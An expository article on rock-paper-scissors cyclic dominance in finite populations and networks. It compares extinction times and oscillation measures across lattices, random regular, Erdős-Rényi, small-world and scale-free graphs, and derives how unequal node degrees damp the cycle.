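# How unequal numbers of neighbours affect the survival of rock-paper-scissors strategies on networks

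## Rock-paper-scissors in finite populations and on networks

Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest example of cyclic dominance, a relation in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Biologists and physicists use it as a model of coexistence. Each member of a population plays one of the three strategies, and winning strategies spread at the expense of losing ones. As a strategy becomes more common, the one that beats it does better, so in an infinite population the three can take turns being the most common forever. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one strategy, and then one of the remaining two beats the other.

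How long this takes depends partly on who meets whom. In a well-mixed population anyone can meet anyone, while on a network each individual meets only its neighbours. The loss may come far later or somewhat sooner on a network than in a well-mixed population. One possible explanation is degree heterogeneity, which is how much nodes differ in their number of neighbours.

The best-known living example comes from a 2002 experiment by Benjamin Kerr and colleagues with three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One strain produces a toxin called colicin, another is sensitive to it and the third is resistant. According to *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, producers kill sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones because resistance slows growth, and resistant cells outcompete producers. All three strains survived the full week of the experiment, about 66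 generations, on the undisturbed surface of a plate. In shaken flasks, the producers and the sensitive cells both fell below detectable numbers within the week. The result was much the same on plates where the experimenters scrambled the pattern at each daily transfer, so the losses were caused by mixing rather than by the liquid.

The standard model strips all this down to a payoff matrix. Each entry is what the row player gets from one meeting.

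| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum: whatever one player gains, the other loses.

### The well-mixed population

Let x, y and z be the shares of rock, paper and scissors, so that x + y + z = 1. A rock player who meets random opponents earns z − y on average, a paper player x − z, and a scissors player y − x. The replicator equation, the usual model of an infinite population, makes each share grow in proportion to itself and to the gap between its payoff and the population's average payoff. In a zero-sum game that average is zero, which leaves

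dx/dt = x(z − y)

dy/dt = y(x − z)

dz/dt = z(y − x)

All three rates vanish when each share is one third. To see what happens elsewhere, differentiate the product of the shares:

d(xyz)/dt = xyz [(z − y) + (x − z) + (y − x)] = 0

The terms in the bracket cancel, so the product never changes. It is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 1/27, and it is zero wherever a strategy is missing. Each possible mixture can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with a pure population at each corner. Mixtures with the same product then form a closed loop around the centre. Loops near the centre are almost round, and those near the edges are almost triangular. The population keeps moving around the loop it starts on. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, derive an angular frequency of 1/√3 for small loops, or about 11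 time units per turn, where each individual has one reaction per time unit on average.

A small push moves the population to a neighbouring loop, where it stays without returning or moving further out. Such an equilibrium is neutrally stable.

### Why chance ends the cycle

In a finite population, the product is no longer constant. In a population of 300 with 120 rock, 100 paper and 80 scissors players, the product of the three counts is 960,000. It falls by 1,680 if one paper player switches to rock and rises by 1,520 if one rock player switches to paper. If these two switches are equally likely, the product falls by 80 on average.

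Selection makes some moves more likely than others, but its effects on the product cancel over the three pairs of strategies, by the same algebra that closed the loops, so only the loss from randomness remains. Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, derive a formula for one copying rule which implies that the product shrinks on average by a fraction 3/N² at each update step (each attempted strategy change). For N = 300, it shrinks by one part in 30,000 per step, or about 1% per sweep of N steps. Claussen and Traulsen (2008), in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations*, average the drift over all possible mixtures and get 1/(20N²) per step towards the edge for all four copying rules they compare.

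Without mutation or immigration, a lost strategy cannot return, so a population that reaches the edge of the triangle cannot leave it. Reichenbach and colleagues treat the approach to the edge as a random walk. Near the equilibrium, in suitable coordinates, the mean squared distance from the centre grows as t/(3N). The walk ends at a boundary of radius R, which it reaches after a mean time of 3R²N. R is uncertain because the real boundary is a triangle, not a circle. Estimates of 1/3 and 1/√3 give times of 0.33N and N. The midpoint of the two radii gives 0.62N, which agrees very well with simulated populations of 100, 200 and 500. The proportionality to N therefore follows from the theory, but the coefficient 0.62 depends partly on a convenient choice of radius.

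Schütt and Claussen measured the time directly. They simulated three copying rules, with 1,000 runs for each data point, and recorded the mean extinction time, i.e. the average time until the first of the three strategies disappears. For the zero-sum game all three rules gave

mean extinction time ≈ (0.54 ± 0.02) N² update steps.

For N = 300, this is 0.54 × 90,000 = 48,600 steps, or 162 sweeps, which is the baseline for judging a network.

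The result does not depend on selection strength, the degree to which payoff differences rather than chance decide who is copied. This is because selection moves the population around a loop, while only chance moves it from one loop to the next. *Crossover Behaviour of 3-Species Systems with Mutations or Migrations* likewise finds no difference in the time scale of extinction between cyclic competition and neutral drift, where no type has an advantage.

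The extinction time in well-mixed populations is reported as scaling with either N or N², depending on the unit of time. Bassler, Frey and Zia (2018), in *Co-evolution of nodes and links*, and Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues (2014), in the review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games*, for example, give N because they count in something like sweeps, each equal to N single steps. Schütt and Claussen count single steps and therefore get N².

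### Growth in proportion to N², and exponential growth

The most important feature of an extinction time is how it grows with population size. Under the baseline, doubling N multiplies the number of steps by four and the number of sweeps by two. If something pulls the population back towards equal shares, the extinction time instead grows roughly as N²e^(cN), where c is a positive constant. The table compares the two cases, using c = 0.01 for illustration.

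| N | sweeps at 0.54 N² steps | sweeps with the extra factor e^(0.01N) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 162 | about 3,300 |
| 600 | 324 | about 130,000 |
| 1,200 | 648 | about 105 million |

If the extinction time grows exponentially with population size, a moderately large population keeps all three strategies for longer than anyone could observe, although coexistence is still strictly temporary. *The effect of habitats and fitness on species coexistence* (2019) classifies coexistence by measuring this time in sweeps and dividing it by the number of sites. As the system gets larger, coexistence is stable if the ratio grows without limit, neutrally stable if the time is proportional to size, and unstable if the ratio tends to zero. Schütt and Claussen do the equivalent with time measured in steps, dividing by N² and plotting the result on a logarithmic scale, where the neutral case is a flat line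 and exponential growth is a rising straight line.

The zero-sum game is on the border between stable and unstable. Claussen and Traulsen change the payoff for losing from −1 to −s. An infinite population spirals in to the equilibrium when s is below 1 and out when s is above 1. In a finite population with s below 1, the inward pull competes with outward drift, and for one copying rule the pull is stronger on average once N exceeds 21/(w(1 − s)), where w is the selection strength. For s = 0.8 and w = 0.5, the threshold is 210 individuals. As expected, the extinction time grows exponentially in Schütt and Claussen's simulations with s = 0.8. Setting s = 1 is convenient for studying networks because any departure from the N² baseline must come from the network or from its interaction with the copying rule. But because this game is on the border, even a weak effect can change how the extinction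 time grows with N.

There is no reason to expect real populations to lie exactly on that border. Claussen and Traulsen cite field data on side-blotched lizards, whose males follow three mating strategies that beat one another in a cycle, as a sign of s below 1, and the *E. coli* experiments as a sign of s above 1. The baseline supports their reading of the bacteria. A flask holds many millions of cells, so at roughly half a sweep per cell, chance alone would need millions of generations to remove a strain, yet two strains could no longer be detected after fewer than 66 generations. Reichenbach and colleagues call their model's extinctions qualitatively consistent with the flask experiment, but the comparison supports little beyond that.

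### How the networks differ

On a network, each individual occupies a node, and links connect the pairs that can interact. A node's degree is its number of neighbours. The degree distribution p(k) is the fraction of nodes with degree k, and its standard deviation is a simple measure of degree heterogeneity. A well-mixed population of N individuals corresponds to the complete graph, in which every node has degree N − 1.

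Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Stabilization of biodiversity in the coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors game on complex networks*, compare the widest range of networks, all with a mean degree of 4 or 8. They use only connected networks, in which a path joins any two nodes, because separate pieces would be separate populations.

The simplest case is the square lattice. Each node is linked to its 4 or 8 nearest neighbours, and the lattice wraps round so that no node lies on a boundary. The average number of links on the shortest path between two nodes grows with the number of nodes N as √N, faster than the log N growth in a randomly wired network.

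In a random regular graph, every node has the same number of neighbours, as in a lattice, but links don't depend on distance. Schütt and Claussen start with N unlinked nodes and add links one at a time between nodes that still need neighbours, favouring pairs that need many. If the procedure gets stuck or leaves the network disconnected, they start again. Szabó, Szolnoki and Izsák, in *Rock-scissors-paper game on regular small-world networks*, reach the same kind of graph by gradually rewiring a square lattice. They cut a link between sites A and B and join B to a random site C. C now has one neighbour too many, so they cut one of its old links and join the site that lost that link to another random site. They repeat this until they join the last site left short of a neighbour to A. Every site then has four neighbours, as before. Q is the fraction of links that are random, so Q = 0 gives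 the lattice and Q = 1 the random regular graph.

For an Erdős-Rényi graph, one links each pair of nodes independently with the same small probability. In a large network the degrees then follow a Poisson distribution,

p(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

where m is the mean degree. To hold the mean exactly fixed, Schütt and Claussen scatter a set number of links at random and keep the graph only if it is connected. (The number must be Nm/2, since each link adds to the degree of two nodes. Their printed recipe has Nm, which would double the mean.) Connectedness is a demanding condition here. At a mean degree of 4 about 1.8% of nodes would get no link at all, five or six nodes in a graph of 300, so nearly every draw of that size fails.

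A Barabási-Albert network grows from a small, fully linked core. Each new node links to a fixed number of existing nodes, chosen with probability proportional to their degree, so a node with 20 neighbours is four times as likely to receive the next link as a node with 5. Nodes that gain links early therefore tend to attract more, and some become hubs, with degrees far above the mean. Masuda and Konno (2006), in *Networks with Dispersed Degrees Save Stable Coexistence of Species in Cyclic Competition*, use such networks with five links per new node, which gives a mean degree of about 10. The degree distribution follows a power law, falling off as k^(−3), and networks with such distributions are called scale-free. Because the growth process also affects how nodes of different degrees are linked to each other, Schütt and Claussen add a control network with the same degrees but otherwise random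 wiring.

The Watts-Strogatz small-world network starts as a ring on which each node has links to its nearest neighbours on both sides. Each link's far end then moves, with some probability, to a random node. A few of these shortcuts bring distant parts of the ring close together while most neighbourhoods stay intact. Schütt and Claussen use a probability of 0.25 throughout. The moved ends land unevenly, so the degrees vary a little, unlike those in the rewired lattice of Szabó and colleagues. This difference matters when studying the effect of unequal degrees, although both networks are called "small-world".

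In a network with Gaussian degrees, the experimenter can set the spread of degrees directly. Each node draws a target degree from a normal distribution, and links are then added at random to meet these targets. Masuda and Konno vary the standard deviation, while Schütt and Claussen fix it at a third of the mean and redraw any target of zero or less.

For large networks with a mean degree of 4, these recipes imply the following spreads.

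| Network | Standard deviation of the degree |
|---|---|
| Square lattice | 0 |
| Random regular | 0 |
| Watts-Strogatz, rewiring probability 0.25 | about 0.9 |
| Gaussian, as in Schütt and Claussen | about 1.3 |
| Erdős-Rényi | 2 |
| Barabási-Albert | no fixed value; grows slowly with N |

The two networks at the top have identical degrees but very different distances, so degree heterogeneity cannot explain any difference between them.

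### Three measures of stability

The mean extinction time is the most direct measure of survival. Schütt and Claussen start every run with equal shares of the three strategies and count the steps until one is gone. Where this time grows exponentially with population size, simulations soon take too long to finish, so only small or moderate populations can be studied this way.

Masuda and Konno mostly look at populations in which all three strategies survive. They run a network of 5,000 nodes past its initial transient, compute the standard deviation of each strategy's share over time, and average the three values. Large fluctuations make coexistence precarious, because a strategy that regularly becomes rare can easily die out. The measure works only if coexistence lasts long enough for the population to settle, so this comparison leaves out the random regular graph, where coexistence does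 not last.

Szabó and colleagues measure the area of the limit cycle, a single loop in the triangle of mixtures that the population approaches from inside and outside, whereas in the neutral case no loop attracts the population. They divide the area inside the loop by its largest possible value. The result is 0 when the population settles at equal shares and approaches 1 as the loop nears the triangle's edges. It therefore measures the size of the global oscillation, the population-wide cycle in which each strategy becomes common in turn. Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Biodiversity in models of cyclic dominance is preserved by heterogeneity*, use the same quantity.

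No fixed formula converts these measures into one another. The area describes a practically infinite population. Szabó and colleagues used between 160,000 and about 10 million sites, and Szolnoki and Perc up to 4 million, so that no strategy would die out by accident. An area of 0.9 suggests that a smaller population would often come close to losing a strategy, but it does not show how long that loss would take. Masuda and Konno's fluctuations depend on the size of the network and combine regular oscillation with noise. Even for a perfectly regular, small, round cycle the scales differ, because the area grows with the square of the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.05 in each share corresponds to a relative area of about 0.03, and one of 0.1 to about 0.11. Without a regular cycle, the standard deviation can be well above zero even though the limit cycle has no area.

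The models also measure time differently. In Masuda and Konno's model, a node changes strategy at a rate proportional to its number of threatening neighbours, whereas in Schütt and Claussen's, each time step is one attempted change, regardless of the node. Any of the three measures can be used to rank networks from fragile to robust within a single study. If the update rules are similar, it is reasonable to compare these rankings across studies, but not the values themselves.

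## Networks in which every node has the same number of neighbours

The effect of unequal degrees has to be separated from the effect of random links. The rewired lattices of Szabó and colleagues provide a control for this, because they have random links but every site still has four neighbours.

Their game has no payoffs. Each step picks a random site and one of its neighbours at random. If the two hold different strategies, the winner (the "predator") always takes over the loser's (the "prey's") site, whichever was picked first. In a well-mixed population, this rule gives the same equations as the zero-sum game, apart from a constant factor in the speed, so the neutral loops remain the baseline.

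Making a fraction Q of the links random on a lattice of N sites takes −2N ln(1 − Q) rewiring steps. The logarithm accounts for steps that swap one random link for another. At Q = 0.067, a value that matters below, a lattice of 160,000 sites needs about 22,000 steps. The formula gives infinity at Q = 1, so the completely rewired network is built directly as a random regular graph.

### Why all three strategies survive on a lattice

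On the unrewired lattice, each strategy settles at an average share of one third. *Evolutionary games on graphs* (Szabó and Fáth, 2007) describes how patches of rock, paper and scissors chase one another across the lattice, with the fronts between them advancing by about one site per sweep. The share of individuals still alive falls by a factor of e roughly every two sweeps. About 74% of neighbouring pairs hold the same strategy, compared with a third in a random arrangement, so only about a quarter of invasion attempts succeed.

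Each site goes through its own cycle, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. *Globally synchronized oscillations in complex cyclic games* (Rulquin and Arenzon, 2014) treats each site as a small oscillator. Close neighbours are at roughly the same stage of the cycle, but this similarity fades over a typical distance of only 2.8 lattice units. A lattice of 1,000 by 1,000 sites thus contains many thousands of patches at different stages. When rock is common in one patch, paper or scissors is common in another, and the differences cancel out in the totals across the whole lattice.

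This pulls the population towards equal shares, which doesn't happen in a well-mixed population. If a simulation starts with unequal shares, they spiral in to one third each instead of following a neutral loop. A strategy that disappears from one neighbourhood returns with the next front. Simulations on lattices smaller than about 10 by 10 sites still end with a single strategy, but the risk of extinction falls very quickly as the lattice grows.

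Local contact alone does not keep all three strategies alive. On a one-dimensional chain, the population consists of blocks of a single strategy, and the boundaries between blocks move left or right. When two boundaries meet, the block between them vanishes, and nothing creates new blocks. According to Szabó and Fáth, the average block length grows in proportion to t^(3/4), where t is time, so on a finite chain one strategy eventually holds every site. In two dimensions, the boundaries become ragged and their overhanging pieces cut off new islands, so small patches keep forming.

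### How shortcuts synchronise the local cycles

A random link joins neighbourhoods that may be far apart on the original lattice. Suppose paper has already replaced rock in one neighbourhood, while rock still fills the other. Paper can invade the second neighbourhood through the link, but rock cannot invade the first, so the region that is behind catches up. With enough such links, distant regions go through the cycle together. Their rises and falls then no longer cancel out in the totals, and each strategy's share of the whole population begins to oscillate.

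In the simulations of Szabó and colleagues, this global oscillation starts at Q = 0.067. Below that value the shares always settle at one third, and above it they approach a limit cycle. The area of the cycle at first grows in proportion to Q − 0.067, so the width of the swings grows as the square root of that difference. This is the standard pattern for a Hopf bifurcation, in which a steady state gives way to a cycle. The area continues to grow with Q and reaches 0.980 of its maximum on the random regular graph. Random fluctuations blur the threshold except in very large populations.

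An area of 0.980 means each strategy regularly becomes very rare. Szabó and Fáth report that the product of the three shares varies by only a few per cent along the limit cycle, so the cycle has nearly the same shape as a neutral loop. On a neutral loop with this area, the product is about 0.0004 and each strategy falls to about 0.15% of the population once per cycle, which is about 1,500 individuals in a population of a million and less than one individual in a population of 300.

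Extinction times from Rulquin and Arenzon fit this estimate. They used the same rewiring procedure for a game with four species, in which each species beats the next in a ring and additional invasions between opposite species succeed at a rate χ between 0 and 1. On random regular graphs of degree four with χ of 0.4 or more, one species dies out early. The other three then play rock-paper-scissors, with one invasion slower than the others unless χ = 1. The time until only one species remains, counted in sweeps, at first grows more slowly than the population size N, then exponentially once N is large enough. In a well-mixed population this time is proportional to N, so random wiring with equal degrees seems to hasten extinction in small populations and delay it in large ones. The comparison is rough because the three remaining species have unequal shares when the fourth dies out.

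The four species coexist less readily when χ is small. At χ = 0, when the ring is the only cycle, they need fewer shortcuts than three species to synchronise, but coexistence ends at a Q slightly above 0.3. On the fully random graph, the time to the last extinction grows only logarithmically with N. A random regular graph of degree four therefore does not protect coexistence in every cyclic game, although it does so for three strategies in a large population.

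### Why a little mixing is worse than full mixing

Szabó and colleagues also tried random links that last for a single attempt. The lattice stays intact, but with probability P the chosen site meets a random site from the whole population instead of a neighbour. Raising P from 0 to 1 changes the model from a pure lattice to a well-mixed population.

Temporary links have a much stronger effect than permanent ones. Global oscillation starts at P = 0.020, less than a third of the value for permanent links. The cycle widens as P increases, and above P = 0.170 the population spirals out to the edge of the triangle and one strategy takes over. Permanent rewiring of the square lattice never leads to this in a sufficiently large population, even at Q = 1. One likely reason is that temporary links keep joining new pairs of sites, whereas a permanent link always joins the same two.

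Coexistence is stable with very little mixing and fails with a moderate amount. When mixing is complete (P = 1), the population follows neutral loops again. A large population loses strategies faster at P = 0.2 than it would if it were well mixed, because the strategies' shares move steadily outwards instead of just drifting randomly.

Feldager, Mitarai and Ohta (2016), in *Deterministic extinction by mixing in cyclically competing species*, worked out where such an outward push comes from. They place the individuals on a ring, where each can invade its two neighbours. Random pairs of individuals also swap places, and v is the average number of swaps per individual per unit of time. If v were infinite, a predator with share a and a prey with share b would be neighbours as often as chance dictates. At a large but finite v such pairs are rarer, by a fraction

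(1 − a + b)/(4v).

Predators meet prey less often than they would under full mixing, because a predator that has just taken a neighbour's site has its own offspring beside it until the next swap. This affects rare predators more than common ones. A predator with a 10% share facing prey with 80% loses a fraction 1.7/(4v) of these meetings, while one with 80% facing prey with 10% loses only 0.3/(4v). A rare strategy therefore recovers more slowly, while its predator, if common, is hardly slowed.

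For three strategies with shares x, y and z, the effect on their product is

d(xyz)/dt = −xyz [(x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)²]/(4v),

plus smaller terms of order 1/v². The bracket is zero only when the shares are equal, so every other mixture moves towards the edge. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25% and ten swaps per unit of time, the product falls by about 0.09% per unit of time. Unlike the loss due to chance, this one does not shrink as the population grows. Only an infinite swap rate removes it.

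The derivation holds for fast mixing on a ring, not for a lattice with temporary links. A ring also lacks the lattice's inward pull, and Feldager and colleagues accordingly find that no swap rate, however low, keeps all three strategies safe from extinction. Their analysis is only approximate when mixing is slow, however. On the lattice, the inward pull is the stronger effect below P = 0.020. It is the weaker one above P = 0.170, as one would expect if the same shortage of prey next to rare predators occurs there.

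### Dimension, clustering and the number of neighbours

In *Phase transitions for rock-scissors-paper game on different networks*, Szolnoki and Szabó (2004) repeated the experiment with six starting lattices and up to 10 million sites. Within each lattice, all nodes have the same number of neighbours, and rewiring preserves this. The lattices differ in dimension, number of neighbours and clustering, which is the fraction of a node's pairs of neighbours that are linked to each other. One of them, the ladder, consists of two parallel chains joined by rungs and is practically one-dimensional.

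| Starting lattice | Degree | Clustering before rewiring | Oscillation starts at Q | Outcome at Q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 3 | 0 | 0.210 | cycle with area 0.750 |
| Honeycomb | 3 | 0 | about 0.068 | cycle with area 0.750 |
| Square | 4 | 0 | 0.067 | cycle with area 0.980 |
| Kagomé (triangles and hexagons) | 4 | 1/3 | about 0.068 | cycle with area 0.980 |
| Triangular | 6 | 2/5 | about 0.068 | one strategy takes over |
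| Cubic | 6 | 0 | 0.0103 | one strategy takes over |

The share of random links needed for oscillation depends mainly on the lattice's dimension. It is the same for all four two-dimensional lattices, within simulation error, although their degrees range from three to six. Compared with these, the cubic lattice needs a far smaller share and the ladder needs about three times as much. Shorter paths make synchronisation possible but cannot fully explain the threshold. In a large network, even a tiny share of random links makes the average distance grow only as log N, yet oscillation on the square lattice doesn't start until about one link in fifteen is random.

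In an earlier study of epidemics on a rewired ring, Marcelo Kuperman and Guillermo Abramson found a similar threshold and linked it to the loss of clustering. The lattices in the table are evidence against that explanation for rock-paper-scissors. The triangular and square lattices begin to oscillate at nearly the same Q, although the triangular lattice has substantial clustering and the square lattice has none. Across all six lattices, clustering at the onset of oscillation ranges from 0.0004 to 0.3.

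After complete rewiring, the outcome depends only on the degree, not on the starting lattice. With three neighbours per node, the cycle fills 0.750 of the triangle. By the same estimate as before, each strategy falls to about 3% of the population at its rarest, or nine individuals in 300, compared with 0.15% for degree four. With six neighbours there is no stable cycle, and one strategy takes over once Q exceeds 0.378 on the rewired cubic lattice or 0.405 on the rewired triangular lattice. Szolnoki and Szabó expect the same for all higher degrees.

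Even at degree three, one strategy takes over the random regular graph when temporary links account for more than 7.9% of the attempts.

The usual approximations explain only part of this. The mean-field approximation, which ignores who is next to whom, gives neutral loops on every network. The pair approximation follows the strategies of linked pairs and treats everything further away as if it acted only through them. For common degree k and equal shares, it predicts that a fraction

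(k + 1)/(3(k − 1))

of linked pairs hold the same strategy. This is 67% for degree three, 56% for degree four and 47% for degree six, and it approaches the random value of 33% as k grows. The approximation also predicts ever-growing oscillations, with a slower outward spiral at higher degrees. A random regular graph therefore approaches the neutral behaviour of a well-mixed population only when each node has a great many neighbours.

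The pair approximation predicts growing oscillations, which is right for degree six but wrong for degrees three and four. It is also wrong for the square lattice, for which the approximation gives the same result as for a random regular graph of the same degree. Approximations that use larger clusters are more accurate. On the graph with degree three, a calculation using clusters of six connected sites gives a limit cycle close to the simulated one. Szabó and Fáth conjecture that local fluctuations stop the oscillations from growing, and that these fluctuations matter more when each site has fewer neighbours. Their conjecture fits the results for the three degrees in the table.

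Because the cut-off for coexistence under this invasion rule lies between four and six neighbours, a random regular graph as dense as Masuda and Konno's networks, or the denser of Schütt and Claussen's, would lose coexistence. If a heterogeneous network with a mean degree of 8 or 10 keeps all three strategies, random wiring cannot be the reason, provided that the update rule is comparable. At a mean degree of 4, a random regular graph also keeps all three in large populations, so the contrast with a heterogeneous network is weaker.

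The update rule limits how far the results above apply, because they all assume that predators never fail and that the strategies are equally strong. Unequal invasion rates can suppress the global oscillation even if the network stays the same. Extinction times on Watts-Strogatz networks and random regular graphs have to be measured separately for payoff-dependent copying.

### An asymmetric game with a critical degree

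The number of neighbours per node also matters to whether a population in which almost everyone plays one strategy can keep out a few mutants of the other two. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026) study this in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, using random regular graphs with up to 200 nodes and 10 initial mutants. At each step an individual reproduces, with a probability that rises with its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. They assume weak selection and use the pair approximation.

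A resident strategy passes their test if it is fitter than each mutant type and each mutant type is less likely to take over the population than it would be by chance alone. In an infinite well-mixed population, no strategy in a rock-paper-scissors game can resist invasion.

The game that they study differs from the zero-sum version. It starts from payoffs under which meeting one's own kind is the worst outcome, and then strategy 3 gets a higher payoff against itself than the other two get against themselves. Write a_ij for what strategy i earns from j. When mutants are few and the population is large, the condition for strategy 3 to be fitter than mutant i reduces to

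(a₃₃ − a_ii) + (k − 2)(a₃₃ − a_i3) > 0.

The first bracket compares what each strategy earns against its own kind, and the second compares what each earns against strategy 3. Offspring settle next to their parents, so individuals meet their own kind more often than expected from their share of the population. These meetings have a large effect when each individual has few neighbours. As k grows, the second bracket dominates, and it is negative for the strategy that beats 3.

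Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0.9, while strategies 1 and 2 earn 0 against themselves and strategy 3 earns 0.8. Against its predator, strategy 3 then needs 0.8 − 0.2(k − 2) > 0, where k is the number of neighbours per node, so k must be less than six. If all three strategies earned the same against themselves, the 0.8 term would be zero and strategy 3 would fail for every k above two.

In this game a low degree helps one strategy to dominate, whereas in Szolnoki and Szabó's simulations it keeps all three strategies present. The results are compatible because the games differ. Here strategy 3 has an advantage among its own kind and begins with hardly any competitors, while in Szolnoki and Szabó's game the three strategies are equally strong and begin with equal shares. Dubey and Chakraborty derive the critical degree for networks in which every node has the same degree k, so their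 analysis gives no evidence on degree heterogeneity.

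## Fixed invasion rates on random and scale-free networks

Masuda and Konno study the game without payoffs, in which predators always replace their prey, on networks whose nodes have unequal degrees. Each paper node takes over each neighbouring rock node at a rate of 1 per unit of time, and the same rate applies to scissors against paper and to rock against scissors. A node therefore changes strategy at a rate equal to the number of its neighbours that beat it.

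Nodes with more neighbours change strategy more often. When the three strategies are equally common, a third of a node's neighbours beat it on average, so a node of degree k changes k/3 times per unit of time. A node of degree 4 keeps its strategy for 0.75 time units on average, and a hub of degree 100 for 0.03. In a random regular graph, all nodes change at the same average rate.

The procedure of Szabó and colleagues would produce smaller differences in speed than Masuda and Konno's rule on the same network. It picks a site and then one of its neighbours, so a node of degree k takes part in one contest per sweep as the first pick and about k/m more as the neighbour, where m is the mean degree. With a mean degree of 6, nodes of degree 4 and 8 would have 1.67 and 2.33 contests per sweep, a ratio of 1.4, compared with 2 under Masuda and Konno's rule.

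### Equations for each degree class

Masuda and Konno group the nodes into classes by degree. Let x_k, y_k and z_k be the shares of rock, paper and scissors among nodes of degree k. How these shares change depends on the strategies of the nodes' neighbours, and an average neighbour differs from an average node.

To see why, count the ends of links. A network of N nodes has N p(k) nodes of degree k, which together hold k N p(k) link ends out of a total of N m. If the wiring is random, a link is equally likely to lead to any of these ends. The node at the other end therefore has degree k with probability

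k p(k)/m.

Suppose half the nodes have degree 4 and half have degree 8. A random neighbour then has degree 4 with probability 1/3 and degree 8 with probability 2/3, so the mean degree is 6.67 for neighbours and 6 for nodes. The gap is much wider in a Barabási-Albert network of 5,000 nodes with a mean degree of 10, where the mean degree of a random neighbour is about 27.

The probability that a random neighbour plays rock is the average over all degree classes, weighted in this way:

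X = Σ k p(k) x_k / m

Y and Z are the corresponding probabilities for paper and scissors. A scissors node of degree k has kX rock neighbours on average, each of which takes it over at rate 1. The other invasions work in the same way, so

dx_k/dt = k (z_k X − x_k Y)

dy_k/dt = k (x_k Y − y_k Z)

dz_k/dt = k (y_k Z − z_k X)

If every node has the same degree k, X equals x_k, and the equations become those of the well-mixed population with all speeds multiplied by k. The population therefore moves round the same neutral loops.

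### The equilibrium shares do not depend on the network

At equilibrium, the three flows z_k X, x_k Y and y_k Z must be equal. The factor k cancels, which leaves

x_k : y_k : z_k = 1/Y : 1/Z : 1/X.

The right-hand side is the same for all classes, so hubs and poorly connected nodes have the same mixture of strategies. Their neighbours must also have this mixture, so X = x_k, Y = y_k and Z = z_k. The flows are then equal only if each strategy has a share of one third, whatever the degree distribution.

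Masuda and Konno, in *Multi-state Epidemic Processes on Complex Networks*, obtain the same independence when the three invasion rates differ. Each strategy's share is then proportional to the rate of the invasion between the other two. They contrast this with models of disease. Infection reaches well-connected people more often, but recovery takes equally long for everyone, so a person's risk of being ill at equilibrium depends on degree. The infection rate needed for a lasting epidemic is proportional to the mean degree divided by the mean squared degree, and it falls towards zero as the spread of degrees grows. In rock-paper-scissors with fixed invasion rates, every change of strategy depends on neighbours, so degree affects all the rates equally. (The two authors' rock-paper-scissors model with deaths lacks this property.)

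Unequal degrees therefore cannot change the equilibrium itself. They can only change what happens after a disturbance.

### Two degrees are enough for stability

Masuda and Konno show that the equilibrium is stable in a network where each node has one of two different degrees, however small the difference between them and however few nodes have the less common degree. If all nodes have the same degree, the equilibrium is neutrally stable, as in a well-mixed population.

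The strength of the effect follows from the equations for small disturbances. Write a_k, b_k and c_k for the amounts by which x_k, y_k and z_k exceed one third, and A, B and C for the same amounts among random neighbours. Then

da_k/dt = (k/3)(c_k − a_k + A − B),

and the equations for b_k and c_k follow by moving each letter one place round the cycle. The three deviations in a class add up to zero, so two classes have four independent variables and the system has four eigenvalues. The real part of an eigenvalue is the rate at which a disturbance grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part is the speed of its oscillation.

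When half the nodes have degree 4 and half have degree 8, the eigenvalues are −0.36 ± 3.74i and −2.31 ± 1.64i. Disturbances associated with the second pair die out quickly, so the first pair determines the long-term behaviour. One cycle takes 2π/3.74 = 1.68 time units, during which a disturbance shrinks to e^(−0.36 × 1.68), or about 0.55, of its size. After eight cycles, less than 1% of it is left. If all nodes have degree 6, the eigenvalues are ±3.46i and the disturbance doesn't shrink.

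The same calculation for other pairs of degrees, with half the nodes in each class, gives the following values.

| Degrees | Standard deviation | Leading eigenvalues | Size of a disturbance after one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 0 | ±3.46i | 1.00 |
| 5 and 7 | 1 | −0.09 ± 3.52i | 0.86 |
| 4 and 8 | 2 | −0.36 ± 3.74i | 0.55 |
| 2 and 10 | 4 | −0.65 ± 5.20i | 0.45 |

Doubling the standard deviation of the degree from 1 to 2 makes the damping rate about four times as large, but doubling it again to 4 increases the rate much less. In the network with standard deviation 4, five out of six neighbours have degree 10, so the fast nodes mostly interact with one another.

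The stability result also holds for any larger number of degrees. Take the squared deviations in each class and average them over all nodes:

D = Σ p(k)(a_k² + b_k² + c_k²).

The equations for small disturbances then give

dD/dt = −Σ k p(k)[(x_k − X)² + (y_k − Y)² + (z_k − Z)²].

D can never increase, and it stops falling only when all classes have the same shares. Away from the equilibrium, classes cannot keep the same shares, because their shares change at speeds proportional to k. D therefore keeps falling until each strategy has a one-third share in every class. This argument covers only small disturbances, so it does not show that a population close to losing a strategy would recover.

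When the standard deviation of the degree, σ, is small compared with the mean, each cycle multiplies a disturbance by about

e^(−5.4(σ/m)²).

The damping per cycle therefore depends on the relative spread σ/m. In an Erdős-Rényi graph σ² equals m, so the exponent is −5.4/m and the damping weakens as the graph becomes denser. At a mean degree of 100, a disturbance would still have about 95% of its size after a cycle. At a mean degree of 10, the short formula gives 58%, while solving the equations for the full Poisson distribution gives 63%. For a very large Barabási-Albert network with the same mean degree, the full equations give about 5%, so disturbances almost disappear within a single cycle.

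### Why unequal speeds damp the cycle

Suppose nodes of degree 4 and degree 8 both start with 40% rock, 35% paper and 25% scissors. Rock declines because paper is more common than scissors. Its share among nodes of degree k falls at a rate of 0.04k, which is 0.16 per time unit for degree 4 and 0.32 for degree 8. After a tenth of a time unit, rock has lost about 1.6 percentage points among the degree-4 nodes and 3.2 among the degree-8 nodes, so the two groups no longer have the same mix of strategies.

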